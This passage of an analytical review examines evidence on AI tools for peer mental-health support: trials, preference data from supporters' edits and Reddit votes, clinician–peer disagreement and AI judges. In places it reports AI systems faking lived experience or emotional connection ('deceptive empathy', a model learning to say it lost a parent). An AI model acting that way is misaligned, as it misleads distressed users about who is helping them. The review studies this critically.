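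Sharma and colleagues measured empathy in two ways. An empathy model scored each reply from 0 to 6, and the average rose from 1.48 without HAILEY to 1.77 with it, an increase of 19.6%. In addition, 50 other TalkLife users compared 1,390 pairs of replies, each pair written to the same post. They found the HAILEY reply more empathic in 46.9% of pairs, the other reply more empathic in 37.4%, and the two equal in the rest. Excluding ties, they chose the HAILEY reply about 56% of the time.

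The human comparisons show a modest advantage, but they are more convincing evidence than the model's empathy scores. The suggestion model was rewarded during training for making text more empathic, and according to the preprint's supplement, the training and the trial used the same empathy scale. Supporters who inserted its sentences may therefore have gained points for text that suited the scale. Participants who used the AI more also wrote more empathic replies, but this was clearer in the model's scores than in the human comparisons. The two measures conflicted for 30 further participants, who tried a version that only scored their drafts. The human comparisons are also preference judgments from members of a peer community, which a developer would want to collect.

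The gain was larger for the 91 participants who said they found the replies hard to write. Their average model score was 1.74 with HAILEY and 1.25 without it, a rise of 38.9%, compared with 11.9% for those who had not found it hard. But the researchers chose to examine this subgroup after the trial, and they asked about difficulty only after participants finished writing. HAILEY may have changed who called the task hard, so those who struggled with it may not be comparable to those who struggled without it. The tool plausibly helps struggling writers most, but this result is less certain than the overall one.

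The short lesson on empathy may have mattered as much as the tool. Replies from the group without HAILEY averaged 1.48, while the original TalkLife replies to the same posts averaged 1.11. That difference of 0.37 is larger than the 0.29 difference between the trial's two groups. But it doesn't come from a randomised comparison, and people who volunteer for such a study may care more than most about supporting others.

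For safety, the researchers removed posts that mentioned suicide or self-harm by searching for particular phrases. At least one got through because its author put spaces between the letters of "cut". The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about how supporters would use AI suggestions when someone is suicidal, which is when a bad suggestion could do the most harm.

### Later trials of practice and feedback

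HAILEY helped people with the reply they were writing, while later tools have tried to teach them to write better replies on their own. Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, recruited 94 novice counsellors with less than a year of relevant experience. Each chatted with three AI patients. During the second chat, a randomly chosen group could also read AI feedback on the replies they had sent, including suggested alternatives.

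Text classifiers then counted how many replies showed strong use of each skill. Between the first and last chats, the share of strongly empathic replies rose by 5.4 percentage points in the feedback group and fell by 9.6 points in the group without feedback. The rise alone could be due to chance, but the 15-point difference between the groups probably isn't (p = 0.001). The feedback group also improved at asking questions and reflecting back what the patient said, though not by significantly more than the other group.

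Practice alone may have reduced empathy because the AI patients did not respond any differently to it. The patients resisted advice, and both groups learned to give less inappropriate advice, but novices without feedback had little reason to keep showing empathy. These novices still became more confident in skills such as listening, so their own sense of progress was misleading.

The feedback model and the classifiers were trained largely on the same collection of expert-annotated peer-counselling transcripts, so the feedback group was practising for something close to the standard that the classifiers applied, much as in HAILEY. Everyone in the study practised with AI, so the study can't show whether AI practice works better than ordinary training.

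In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), Louie, Converse and colleagues tested a spoken version of the tool with 25 psychotherapy students over five weeks. After each practice session, the system randomly assigned one of four types of review, which came with or without AI feedback and asked about either the whole session or particular replies. Students rated AI feedback combined with questions about particular replies as the most useful, at 5.90 out of 7. Reviews with no AI feedback and questions about the whole session scored 4.61, but a software fault affected about half of the reviews that asked about the whole session.

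Students scored worse on one skill after the review they liked most. In the next session, the share of replies with strong questions was about 13 percentage points lower than after the basic review (95% confidence interval 1 to 25). The researchers suggest that students were trying approaches the classifiers didn't measure, but it's also possible that the feedback made their questioning worse. Either way, developers can't assume that a suggestion improves supporters' replies because supporters like it.

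Kumar and colleagues ran a larger trial with 968 members of the public, who tried to support an AI playing someone with a problem such as losing a job. After personal feedback from an AI coach, 21.6% improved by more than measurement error would explain, compared with 2.9% of those who had no coaching. An AI judge scored the conversations, but in a follow-up, human raters also tended to find the higher-scoring ones more empathic. The coaching moved people towards the researchers' standard, which included talking less about themselves. Before using such coaching, a peer-support organisation would have to decide whether it wants its supporters to meet that standard.

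### What an accepted, edited or ignored suggestion reveals

None of these trials used supporters' choices to train an assistant, but a developer could. Suppose a peer supporter drafts this reply to the man in the car: "Don't listen to your sister. I was a mess for a year after my mum died." The tool suggests replacing the first sentence with "It must hurt to hear her call it an excuse."

| What the supporter does | Preference it suggests | Other possible explanations |
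|---|---|---|
| Accepts the suggestion | The suggestion over the drafted sentence | Clicking is quicker than rewriting, or the supporter assumes the tool knows better |
| Changes it to "That must sting, coming from her" | The supporter's new sentence over the suggestion, and probably over the draft | The supporter only wants it to sound like them |
| Sends the draft unchanged | The drafted sentence over the suggestion | The supporter never read the suggestion, or had no time to consider it |

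A peer supporter's edit to an AI suggestion is more informative than an acceptance or a suggestion left unused. An edit shows that the supporter read the suggestion, and it provides wording they were willing to send. An acceptance shows only that the supporter preferred the suggestion to their own draft, and a novice's draft may be easy to improve on. A suggestion may go unused for almost any reason.

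A developer could easily misread unused suggestions in HAILEY's logs. Of the 116 participants whose behaviour the researchers could classify, 26 never asked for a suggestion. Their replies averaged only 1.13 on the empathy score, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that consulting the AI could have helped them. But the control group averaged 1.48 without AI, so the lack of suggestions can't explain the low score. These 26 people were probably less skilled or less motivated to begin with. If a developer counted their replies as preferred to AI suggestions they had never seen, the assistant would learn from some of the weakest replies in the trial.

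Among the 65 participants who consulted HAILEY often, 42 typically accepted suggestions with a click, 12 reworked the ideas in their own words and 11 used none. The psychotherapy students rewrote more, perhaps because their tool prompted them to. Students saw their reply next to an AI alternative and answered questions about how the two differed, how the patient might have reacted to the alternative and what they would say now. In 17 such cases, students blended the two replies ten times, copied the AI's five times and kept their own twice. These answers would make good preference data because they include reasons. However, students completed questions about particular replies in only 16 of 88 sessions, so the answers come from the students who were most willing to respond, or from the sessions when they were most willing.

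Supporters who are short of time may also leave good suggestions unused, which can make the suggestions look unwanted. In the 2025 trial, 42 of the 94 novices felt at least moderately rushed during their first chat, partly because the AI patients answered almost instantly. One novice asked a patient about something the patient had already mentioned. Another objected that the suggested replies were too long for a live chat, especially one that might last only ten minutes. A supporter with more time, such as one answering a forum post overnight, might have used the same suggestions.

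Deference has the opposite effect, because it makes a poor suggestion look wanted. One novice thought their own reply was fine until they read the AI's version and, in their words, "questioned myself". Some of the peer supporters whom Sim and colleagues observed in Singapore copied suggestions almost word for word. They may have agreed with the suggestions or trusted the tool more than themselves, and a log would look the same either way.

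Suggestions can also arrive too late to use. HAILEY's appeared while the supporter was writing, but the novices in the 2025 trial could read feedback on a reply only after sending it. Some forgot to look until the chat was over, and one regretted not having "course corrected earlier". When a supporter doesn't use a suggestion because it came too late, the developer learns nothing about its quality.

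Some rejections reflect knowledge a developer wants, which would be missing from a log that recorded only that the suggestions went unused. One novice rejected feedback because it wrongly described something the patient had said outright as an assumption. Another had asked "a trip, like a vacation?" so that the patient would bring up drugs himself. A third, who had worked with people who use drugs, found the AI's empathy "a little scary" in a case involving addiction and children, and would have called child protection services.

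Supporters may also reject a suggestion because it isn't true of them. HAILEY users complained that its suggestions implied they had been through the same thing as the person they were answering. A supporter who hasn't lost their father has to delete "I lost my dad too", however comforting it might be. If a supporter who has lost their father keeps the line, an assistant trained on that choice could learn to say that it has lost a parent.

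Collecting this data could also affect the community. Kim and colleagues interviewed 15 members of online mental-health communities who had used PeerPen, which drafts replies and suggests edits. Eight mainly read other people's posts, often because they felt uncomfortable writing supportive replies, so the tool could bring in new supporters. Participants liked the help but wanted to decide what a reply should say. They also expected that once such tools became common, readers would doubt replies that people had written without AI.

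A developer could reduce some of these problems by recording how long each suggestion was on screen and occasionally asking why the supporter used or rejected it. During practice chats, where no real person is waiting for help, the tool could sometimes offer a suggestion that experienced supporters have already judged bad. The share of supporters who accept it would roughly measure how much supporters defer to the tool. Other peer supporters could compare the suggested draft with the supporter's final reply without knowing which was which.

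### Learning from what communities upvote

Chandra and colleagues built a dataset called COPES (COmmunity-centered Peer Engaged Support) from posts made on 55 Reddit mental-health forums between 2011 and 2021. They kept posts with at least three non-bot comments, and comments with more upvotes than downvotes. They then used GPT-4.1 to select the posts that asked for peer support, which left 4,455. The researchers checked 100 of the model's decisions and agreed with 91.

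GPT-4.1, not community members, wrote both the preferred and the rejected reply to each post. It wrote the preferred reply by summarising the comments. The researchers first tried to make the rejected replies from downvoted comments, but found that downvotes often reflected engagement rather than relevance, so they had GPT-4.1 write deliberately unhelpful replies, each with one of 11 faults such as minimising the problem or moralising.

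The researchers trained three small models in two stages, first by imitating the preferred replies and then through preference training on the pairs. To score a model, they extracted the recommendations from its replies and checked what share closely resembled the advice in preferred replies to similar posts.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After preference training as well |
|---|---|---|---|
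| Qwen 3-4B Instruct | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MediPhi-Instruct | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Training by imitation greatly improved the two general-purpose models' scores, but the gain for MediPhi, a medical model, could be due to chance. Even after training, about half of the recommendations had no close match. The scores measure only whether a model's advice is similar to the advice in GPT-4.1's summaries. Nobody asked peer supporters or people in distress whether the trained models' replies were better.

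These summaries only weakly reflect the communities' preferences, partly because of how voting works. Reddit automatically counts an upvote from a comment's own author, so a score of 1 can mean that nobody else voted. Other voters may be rewarding a joke or agreeing that the man's sister is cruel, and they may have no experience of grief. Early comments also have more time to collect votes, so a supporter who describes how they got out of the car may get none if they post a day late.

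Chandra and colleagues treat upvotes as only a weak sign of approval. They abandoned downvotes because a downvote can reflect engagement more than relevance, and upvotes may have the same problem. A reaction from the person who wrote the post would be better evidence, since that person at least knows how the reply made them feel. Sharma and colleagues note that their empathy scale correlates with "likes" from the people seeking support.

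The researchers want AI to help people whose posts go unanswered, but COPES contains only posts that attracted several comments. They say almost 35% of posts on health forums get no reply. These posts may be vaguer, more frightening or harder to answer, and the dataset contains no examples of good replies to them.

GPT-4.1's instructions also shaped the preferred replies. It had to give good, actionable ideas, especially from commenters who shared their own experiences, and take every suggestion from a comment. But it could never reveal that it was summarising, and it was allowed to present a commenter's experience with phrases such as "I've found that". A model that imitates these replies may learn to speak as if it had lived through the problem. GPT-4.1 was also barred from using "hold space", which the instructions treated as therapy jargon, although peer-support organisations use the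 phrase.

This emphasis on action may explain why training pushed the models towards problem-solving. Before training, the general-purpose models mostly suggested ways to calm down or see the situation differently. Afterwards they gave more practical advice about changing the situation, though emotion-focused advice was still the most common kind for posts about trauma and abuse. GPT-4.1 had labelled 71% of the training posts as emotion-focused and 37% as problem-focused (a post could have both labels), so the content of the posts alone doesn't explain the shift. Commenters may prefer practical advice, but the instructions would have favoured it even if they didn't. The scoring has a similar bias, because a comment such as "It took me a year too" contains no recommendation to extract.

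Preference training added almost nothing to the scores, likely because the rejected replies were so obviously bad. In COPES, a bad reply to the man in the car might tell him that other people lose parents and still go to work. Clinicians, peer supporters and lay raters would all reject it, and the models in the study were probably unlikely to write it in the first place. A model can learn to tell such a reply from a kind one by tone alone, without learning whether to ask the man first about suicide or about what happened in the car. The researchers didn't test harder pairs, so it's also possible that preference training improved qualities their score doesn't measure.

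PeerPen also relies on votes. Kim and colleagues trained its models on conversations from r/SuicideWatch, a forum for people with suicidal thoughts, and on preference pairs based on the community's votes. They then trained the model that drafts replies further on direct comparisons by paid raters, which avoids some of the problems with votes. The other model edits replies, and in an earlier evaluation, people preferred its edited versions to the originals in 82% of comparisons. But a popular reply on such a forum can be dangerous, and Chandra and colleagues warn that online communities can spread stigma and harmful advice.

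The people who wrote and upvoted these comments were helping one another, and most of them probably never imagined that a developer would train an AI on their comments. When Kim and colleagues asked forum moderators for permission to recruit participants, several communities refused because their members were vulnerable or their norms discouraged research. COPES uses archived public posts, so its researchers didn't have to ask. A developer who asked for permission could also get better data by inviting members to compare two real comments on the same post and explain which one they would rather have received.

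## Where trained peer supporters and clinicians disagree

A developer who collects peer supporters' edits and clinicians' ratings may find that the two groups prefer different replies. The most detailed evidence comes from a study by Sim and colleagues in Singapore, in which peer supporters chatted with a simulated client and mental-health professionals then reviewed the recordings. The professionals criticised much of what the supporters wrote. An experienced peer supporter would probably agree with some of these criticisms, but others may come from judging peer support as if it were counselling.

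### Twelve supporters and a simulated student

The 12 supporters had one to about ten years of experience. All had some training in peer support or in psychological first aid, which is basic techniques for calming and supporting someone in distress. Peer supporters in Singapore don't always need lived experience of mental illness, so some of the 12 may have had none.

Each supporter chatted by text with GPT-4o, which played a student worried about grades and losing touch with friends. After every message from the student, GPT-4o also offered the supporter three kinds of suggested replies: questions in the style of motivational interviewing, expressions of empathy, and reassurance or information. The conversations averaged 34 messages and lasted about half an hour.

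Nine of the 12 supporters used the suggestions, and the reported average adoption rate was 29.1%. That average seems to leave out the three who used none, because the rates in the paper's table of sessions average about 30% for the nine and about 22% for all 12. Rates among the nine ranged from 6% to 70%, and two supporters accounted for half of the 36 messages that drew on a suggestion.

Supporters edited a suggestion 21 times, blended several suggestions nine times and copied one unchanged six times. Seven supporters thought the suggestions broadly matched their training, and one said some were better than what they would have typed.

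Other supporters complained that the suggestions were generic or "textbook", or addressed a problem before the supporter had built rapport. One supporter worried that saying "I'm here for you, you are not alone" too early could make a client dependent. Another preferred open questions or distraction to explicit reassurance. Peer supporters can therefore object to a warm reply for reasons a clinician would recognise.

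### What the professionals objected to

The six professionals were a clinical psychologist, four counsellors and a medical social worker, with 4 to 20 years' experience. Two also volunteered as peer supporters. Each watched and commented on two recorded conversations, and no two professionals reviewed the same one. A second reviewer might have made different criticisms, which is a concern given the Stanford psychiatrists' disagreements.

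The professionals praised supporters for paraphrasing, affirming the client and treating the client's feelings as normal. They most often criticized supporters for giving advice before they understood the problem. They also thought supporters assumed feelings the client had not expressed. In one conversation, a supporter seemed to take the client's agreement as a sign of progress, when the client may only have been trying to please.

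The most serious criticism concerned moments when the client might be at risk. The client told one supporter that it wanted to "escape from all these", which could mean wanting a break from school or wanting to die. The professionals thought it was a critical failing to move towards solutions at such moments without first exploring the distress.

The professionals also judged that 10 of the 12 conversations demanded too much of the client. They objected to double questions, abstract language and advice that the client wasn't ready for as much as to length. One counsellor said that a supporter's messages had "too many words to take in", though supporters' messages averaged about 30 words. The client was a language model and could not be overwhelmed, so these judgments were predictions about how a distressed student would react.

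The counsellors' complaints about pacing had little to do with the length of a conversation. One thought a 20-minute conversation moved too quickly. Another compared a 51-minute conversation to writing to a pen pal, because more than ten minutes of small talk came before any discussion of the client's feelings.

The professionals rated the AI suggestions 4.1 out of 7 on average for how well they fitted the principles of peer support or psychological first aid. A 4 meant a mix of useful and less effective suggestions. In three conversations, the reviewing professional thought some suggestions were better than the supporter's own replies, and these were the only three in which the supporter had used none. One of these supporters sounded so scripted that the counsellor wondered whether a human was writing.

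This preference doesn't show that the suggestions were better peer support. One counsellor called them more consistent with *counselling* practice, which is unsurprising because the researchers had based them partly on motivational interviewing.

Some of the faults also came from the AI's suggestions. When the client said it felt isolated from its friends, one supporter asked whether it wanted advice or a resource, copying the offer of advice word for word from the AI. The professional found this appropriate but unnatural as a first move, and would have asked an open question instead.

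Supporters tended to use suggestions more in conversations where the professionals rated the suggestions lower (a correlation of -0.33). With only 12 conversations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about -0.76 to 0.30, so there may be no such pattern. If the pattern is real, a developer who treated adoption as approval would be training the assistant against the professionals' judgment.

### What the agreement statistics measure

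Sim and colleagues report very low agreement between supporters and professionals in their judgments of the simulated client. Both groups rated how human-like and realistic it was from 1 to 7, and answered yes or no to whether the chat was natural. Neither group scored the quality of the supporters' replies, so the evidence that they disagree about what good support is consists mainly of the professionals' comments.

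| Rating | Agreement | Supporter more favourable | Same | Professional more favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | kappa -0.24 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-like | correlation 0.20 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Realistic | correlation 0.18 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

On average, supporters rated the client higher than the professionals did, by 0.6 points for human-likeness and 1.0 point for realism. But in several conversations the professional gave the higher score, and professionals called the chat natural in eight conversations, compared with seven for supporters. The paper's claim that supporters "consistently" rated the client more favourably is therefore too strong.

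Another problem with the kappa is that the two groups answered different questions. Supporters said whether it felt natural to talk to the client, while professionals said whether the chat between the client and the supporter looked natural. Professionals could therefore answer "no" because of something the supporter wrote.

### One disputed remark

One supporter told the client "I am just like you too", and said they would find people to talk to about their worries. The counsellor who reviewed the conversation thought this didn't suit the client's low energy and missed a chance for deeper reflection. No peer supporters rated the remark, but the principles of peer support suggest they might have seen value in it.

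| Part of the remark | By a counselling standard | By a peer-support standard |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the supporter is just like the client | Turns attention to the supporter and assumes that their experiences match | Puts the two on an equal footing and makes the worry less lonely |
| Says what the supporter would do | Offers a solution before learning what the client has tried | Shares an idea without telling the client what to do |
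| Doesn't ask a question | Gives the client no invitation to say more | Makes the exchange less mutual |

If asked to choose between this remark and a plain question such as "What worries you most about your grades?", a counsellor would probably choose the question. A peer supporter might choose the remark because it offers some fellow feeling, though many would want it to be more specific. The client is also scripted to be losing touch with its friends, so suggesting that it find people to talk to might not have helped much by either group's standard.

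A better disclosure might be "I worried about my grades for a year and hid it from everyone. Have you been able to tell anyone?" This still puts the supporter and client on an equal footing, but it returns the focus to the client. The same counsellor had praised another supporter for drawing on personal experience without overshadowing the client, so they might have liked this version. The counsellor was therefore objecting to how this supporter used self-disclosure, and a rubric that penalised all self-disclosure would misrepresent that objection.

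The professionals also accepted practices such as encouragement and informal reassurance as proper to peer support, even where these departed from counselling norms. They didn't expect supporters to carry out formal risk assessments or structured problem-solving. One professional liked the greetings, emojis and typing quirks that made a supporter seem human.

The professionals were not always clear about which expressions of empathy they would accept. One counsellor praised "I totally get how you're feeling" for conveying empathy, but the professionals also warned against general phrases such as "I understand". The same counsellor wanted a supporter to open with a welcome that included "your presence here matters". The supporter who worried about early reassurance might well have found that excessive.

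The client's instructions may have encouraged some of the behaviour that the professionals criticised. They included a sample conversation in which the client describes its worries and asks, "Does that ever happen to you?" The supporter is meant to validate the client's feelings and perhaps share a personal experience. Later the client asks the supporter to suggest small steps, and the supporter is meant to offer practical ones.

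GPT-4o didn't have to follow the script exactly, and Sim and colleagues don't quote the message before the disputed remark. But supporters can seem evasive if they refuse to answer a direct question, and a client who keeps asking for advice will usually get some. Some of the supporters' apparent bad habits may therefore have been reasonable responses to this client.

### Poor practice or a different job

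The paper's abstract suggests that the disagreements reveal limitations in peer supporters' training. The discussion section more cautiously treats the professionals' views as one perspective and argues that behaviour they criticised, such as self-disclosure and practical advice, may be appropriate in peer support. This argument is more convincing for self-disclosure than for missed signs of risk.

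*Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (Peng, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives the best account of how peer workers see their own job. The researchers held workshops with 16 peer specialists and 10 service users from a New Jersey organisation where people with lived experience provide the support. Participants used comic strips to discuss a proposed AI tool that would recommend services and activities. They didn't rate any AI replies, and no clinicians took part.

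The peer specialists said their authority came from lived experience and from their relationship with the person, and one said "we are not clinicians". They objected to AI that uses words such as "patient" and "compliance" where they would say "service user" and "choice". One warned that even the term "suicidal ideation" could upset people and make them disengage. A clinician might see nothing wrong with a reply that used the term.

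Practical advice is also a large part of this work, because the organisation's staff help people find housing, food and benefits. The specialists cared a great deal about whether someone could act on a suggestion. They complained of AI that recommends a service in another town with no bus route, or eight hours' sleep to someone who doesn't know where they will spend the night. They could therefore object to a reply that met a counsellor's standard for pacing.

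But the same peer specialists would probably have criticised the supporter for missing the client's hint about wanting to escape. One said that "the first thing you always ask is are you safe", and that a response should validate the person and gauge the danger before trying to solve the problem. Missing the hint looks like poor practice by both peer and clinical standards.

Peer workers and clinicians may disagree more about what should happen next. The same specialist warned that a chatbot that automatically calls the police can endanger the person it is meant to protect, and preferred a mobile team that includes a peer and a clinician. Both groups might therefore accept a criterion that rewards asking about safety but disagree about one that rewards contacting the emergency services.

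Early advice is harder to classify. Sim and colleagues report that the supporters tried to avoid giving advice, which suggests that those who gave it fell short of their own standard. One counsellor also criticised a supporter's advice for conflicting with peer-support principles. However, the groups may define advice differently. A supporter who says what they would do may think they are sharing experience, while a counsellor may hear a recommendation.

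Culture might also explain some of the disagreement. Sim and colleagues note that many professional models come from Western psychology and encourage people to talk openly about their feelings. In Singapore, where people often value restraint, brief practical advice may be a natural way to show care. This explanation is plausible, but the professionals met the researchers in person and presumably knew the local norms too. And if people tend to express distress indirectly, a vague remark about wanting to escape deserves more attention.

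A developer could better distinguish between these explanations by asking experienced peer supporters to review the same recordings. If they also objected to the early advice, training would be the more likely problem. If they approved of it, the professionals were probably applying the standards of a different job. Several reviewers from each group would have to judge every conversation, because one peer supporter's disagreement with one counsellor could be purely personal.

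### The few other comparisons

Few studies give peer workers and clinicians the same AI replies to judge. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues, 2024) is the closest to the Singapore study. Seven peer counsellors spent 18 months testing chatbots they had instructed to provide cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people question and reframe negative thoughts. They used the chatbots on themselves in 110 sessions and discussed the results in weekly groups.

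Three licensed psychologists then reviewed 27 sessions led by human peer counsellors and 27 matching sessions led by a chatbot. To create the matching sessions, the researchers kept the client's original messages and had the model write the counsellor's replies. This avoided exposing anyone in distress to an untested chatbot, but meant the client could never react to what the chatbot wrote.

The human peers used small talk and stories from their own lives to build rapport, but this often weakened the session's structure and therapeutic focus, so self-disclosure again had both benefits and drawbacks. The chatbots followed CBT methods more closely but tended to lecture and impose solutions. Holding these peers to a clinical standard was fairer than applying it to volunteers who offer only to listen, because the peers had trained in CBT and were supposed to be delivering it.

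The study doesn't show how often the peer counsellors and psychologists would have preferred the same reply, because they assessed the chatbots in different sessions. A companion paper, *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), merges the two groups' observations into one list of 15 ethical risks. The list is useful for finding faults but doesn't show how far the groups agreed about them.

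The list includes "deceptive empathy", in which a chatbot creates a false sense of emotional connection with phrases such as "I understand". By that standard, an AI assistant that told the student "I am just like you too" would be at fault even if the disclosure suited the conversation. It might also fail to sound like a peer. *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (2026) found that AI replies to caregivers contained fewer traces of lived experience than human peers' replies, even when the researchers told the AI to write like a peer.

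The dispute over self-disclosure matters most for tools that help human supporters write, because an assistant that replies on its own has no personal experience to share. A supporter who hid their worry about grades for a year can truthfully say so, and the developer has to decide whether the tool should encourage it.

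## What expert labels cost and whether AI judges can stand in

If several clinicians and several peer supporters judged every reply, a developer could see where the two groups really differ, but each label would cost several times as much. Many researchers and developers therefore have experts write the standard and an AI judge apply it. This is cheap, but it works much better for some criteria than for others.

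### The price of a small panel

At Stanford, three psychiatrists each scored 360 replies. At an assumed three minutes per reply, that would take 54 hours in total. Some published timings are longer and others shorter. The median CounselBench professional spent about four minutes on each reply, including writing reasons. For the follow-up test, Li and colleagues paid four professionals $210 each to check 216 replies for one named fault per reply, which took five to six hours. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026), three experts with psychiatric training scored ten replies to each of 1,000 conversations, taking 5 to 10 minutes per conversation.

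| Task | Minutes per reply | Hours for 1,080 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| CounselBench: five scales, a yes/no item and written reasons | about 4 | 74 |
| Assumption | 3 | 54 |
| CounselBench follow-up: one yes/no question | about 1.5 | 25–30 |
| Badawi and colleagues: seven scales | 0.5–1 | 9–18 |

The last row works out to four to nine seconds per score, including time to read the reply, so the experts can't have thought for long about most scores.

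The panel's 54 hours would cost roughly $1,900 to $2,300 at the CounselBench fee, which comes to $35–42 an hour. Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, paid two psychotherapists about $60 an hour, and at that rate the panel would cost $3,240. Both are freelance fees, and psychiatrists would probably charge more. These estimates also leave out the cost of recruiting the raters, checking their credentials, writing the rubric and training people to use it.

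An AI company can easily afford a few thousand dollars for expert ratings, but training data requires far more of them. Zhang and colleagues needed scores for about 106,000 replies to build their dataset. At three minutes per reply, the scoring would have taken one clinician about 5,300 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work, and cost $318,000. Having a second clinician score every reply would have doubled the hours and the cost.

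Ratings also go out of date. A clinician's comparison of two replies can still help train a later model, but it doesn't show how safe that model is. Bentley and colleagues published a journal article on VERA-MH, Spring Health's suicide-risk test, in June 2026 and noted that their results reflected an earlier version of the test. AI judges can repeat an evaluation whenever the model or the test changes. In CounselBench, most jobs that used a commercial model finished in under an hour, while the professionals' ratings took well over 100 hours in total.

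### How many raters a stable score needs

Three raters may also be too few. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how many raters a panel needs for its average score to reach a chosen reliability:

k = R(1 - r)/(r(1 - R))

Here r is the reliability of a single rater, k is the number of raters, and R is the reliability the developer wants from their average rating. The formula works because averaging preserves the real differences between replies but divides the variance from raters' individual habits and errors by k.

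Suppose the developer wants the panel's average rating to have a reliability of 0.75, which researchers conventionally call excellent. The Stanford psychiatrists' single-rater ICCs ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. For an ICC of 0.269, towards the top of that range, the formula gives (0.75 × 0.731)/(0.269 × 0.25), or 8.2, so the panel needs nine raters. For the lowest ICC, on boundaries and disclaimers, it gives 31.5, so the panel needs 32. At three minutes a reply and $60 an hour, rating all 360 replies would cost $9,720 with nine raters and $34,560 with 32.

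This money buys a stable average, which may still be wrong. If half of all psychiatrists give a reply 2 for boundaries because it doesn't mention that it comes from an AI, and the other half give it 4, most panels of 32 will average about 3. The developer learns that the profession is divided, but not whether reminding an isolated user that they are talking to an AI would help them. The formula also assumes that the raters' errors are independent, so it doesn't account for biases they share.

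Clearer criteria may be a better use of the money. If separate yes/no items raised the single-rater reliability on boundaries from 0.087 to 0.5, three raters would be enough. If the ICC is low because the replies are too similar, the developer should first collect more varied ones.

### Scarce specialists and distressing material

Badawi and colleagues cite a World Health Organization estimate of 13 mental-health professionals per 100,000 people. Specialists in particular conditions are scarcer. Of the 100 CounselBench professionals, 77 listed depression or anxiety as a specialty and 33 listed crisis intervention, but only four listed obsessive-compulsive disorder and one listed psychosis. Some may not have listed all their expertise, but a developer who wanted nine psychosis specialists would still have to search well beyond a panel of this size. The Stanford psychiatrists disagreed most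 about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations, so the shortage may be worst where a developer needs the most raters.

The work can also be hard on raters. At three minutes per reply, each Stanford psychiatrist would have spent 18 hours on the task, much of it reading about suicide, self-harm and psychosis. Bentley and colleagues' raters had access to their employer's mental-health support.

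Li and colleagues limited the length and number of replies partly to keep the task manageable. They also replaced questions that might cause discomfort and left out some sensitive or potentially distressing topics, including sexuality and religion, which would have needed extensive manual review. These choices are reasonable, but they mean CounselBench can't show how well a model replies to someone whose distress is about their sexuality or faith.

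### Experts write the principles and a model applies them

AI judges can produce training data, as in Zhang and colleagues' dataset, PsychoCounsel-Preference (later renamed PsyCoPref). The researchers worked with experts in social work and psychiatry to write seven principles for a good counselling reply. Four cover empathy, relevance, clarity and the avoidance of harm. The other three are that a reply should encourage self-exploration, support the client's autonomy and suit the client's readiness to change.

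The researchers collected 26,483 client messages from public datasets and had four language models, drawn from a pool of 20, reply to each. GPT-4o then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on each of the seven principles. They averaged each reply's scores and turned two replies into a preference pair only if their averages differed by at least one point. This produced 34,329 pairs for training and 2,324 for testing.

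Two psychotherapists independently judged 200 of the pairs. They agreed with each other on 174 (87%). One matched GPT-4o's choice on 184 pairs and the other on 170 (88.5% on average). If each therapist preferred the first and second replies equally often, 87% agreement would equal a kappa of 0.74, far higher than the Stanford psychiatrists reached. But the researchers had already removed the close calls. The check shows that GPT-4o can usually identify the better reply when it sees a large difference, but not how well it would do on harder pairs.

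Averaging scores across the principles can also hide a serious fault. If one reply scores 1 for avoiding harm and 5 on everything else, and another scores 3 throughout, the harmful reply averages 4.4 and the other 3.0, so the dataset would record the harmful one as preferred. VERA-MH avoids this because a single serious fault results in the worst rating on that dimension. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the weights should ideally depend on the clinical case.

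The researchers trained two reward models on the pairs. On the test pairs, these models chose the same reply as GPT-4o about 98% of the time. The therapists agreed with GPT-4o less often on their sample, but the test pairs were probably easier because each contrasted the highest- and lowest-scoring replies to a message. The reward models seem to have learned GPT-4o's preferences very well, perhaps including some that the therapists don't share.

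The researchers then used a reward model to train an assistant based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. GPT-4o compared the assistant's replies with its own and preferred the assistant's 87% of the time, up from 29% before training. When the researchers asked for replies of similar length, the figure was 77%. Because GPT-4o had also scored the training data, these figures alone would be weak evidence.

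In a better test, the same two therapists also preferred the trained assistant overall, and their verdicts matched GPT-4o's in 82.5% of cases. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because two judges who each chose the trained assistant 82% of the time would agree on about 70% of pairs by chance.

One of the paper's examples shows how the choice of principles limits the judge. A client describes panic attacks and a fear that family members want to poison or kill them. The paper presents the trained assistant's reply as better than GPT-4o's because it is warmer and explores the client's experience in more detail. Neither reply suggests a medical assessment, which many clinicians would want for someone with these symptoms. The seven principles don't include referral, so a judge could apply them faithfully without marking either reply down for this omission. Zhang and colleagues say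 that a therapist should review the assistant's replies before any client sees them.

### Generous scores and missed faults

CounselBench provides some of the strongest evidence against relying on AI judges. Li and colleagues gave nine models the same rubric and the same 400 replies that the professionals had rated. Here are the professionals' overall scores and those of three of the AI judges:

| Rater | GPT-4's replies | Llama 3.3's replies | Gemini 1.5 Pro's replies | Online therapists' replies |
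|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 3.28 | 4.29 | 3.26 | 2.60 |
| GPT-4 | 4.57 | 5.00 | 4.89 | 4.33 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.79 | 4.67 | 4.10 | 3.79 |
| GPT-5 | 3.10 | 3.92 | 3.43 | 3.17 |

GPT-4 gave every Llama 3.3 reply full marks, so a developer could not use its overall scores to choose between two of those replies. GPT-5 gave much lower scores and rated two of the three models slightly lower than the professionals did. It was clearly better calibrated than GPT-4, but it still overrated the therapists.

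Li and colleagues also object that every AI judge ranked Gemini above GPT-4, although the professionals ranked it lower. This is weak evidence against the judges, because the professionals' scores for the two models differed by only 0.02 points, which could easily be chance.

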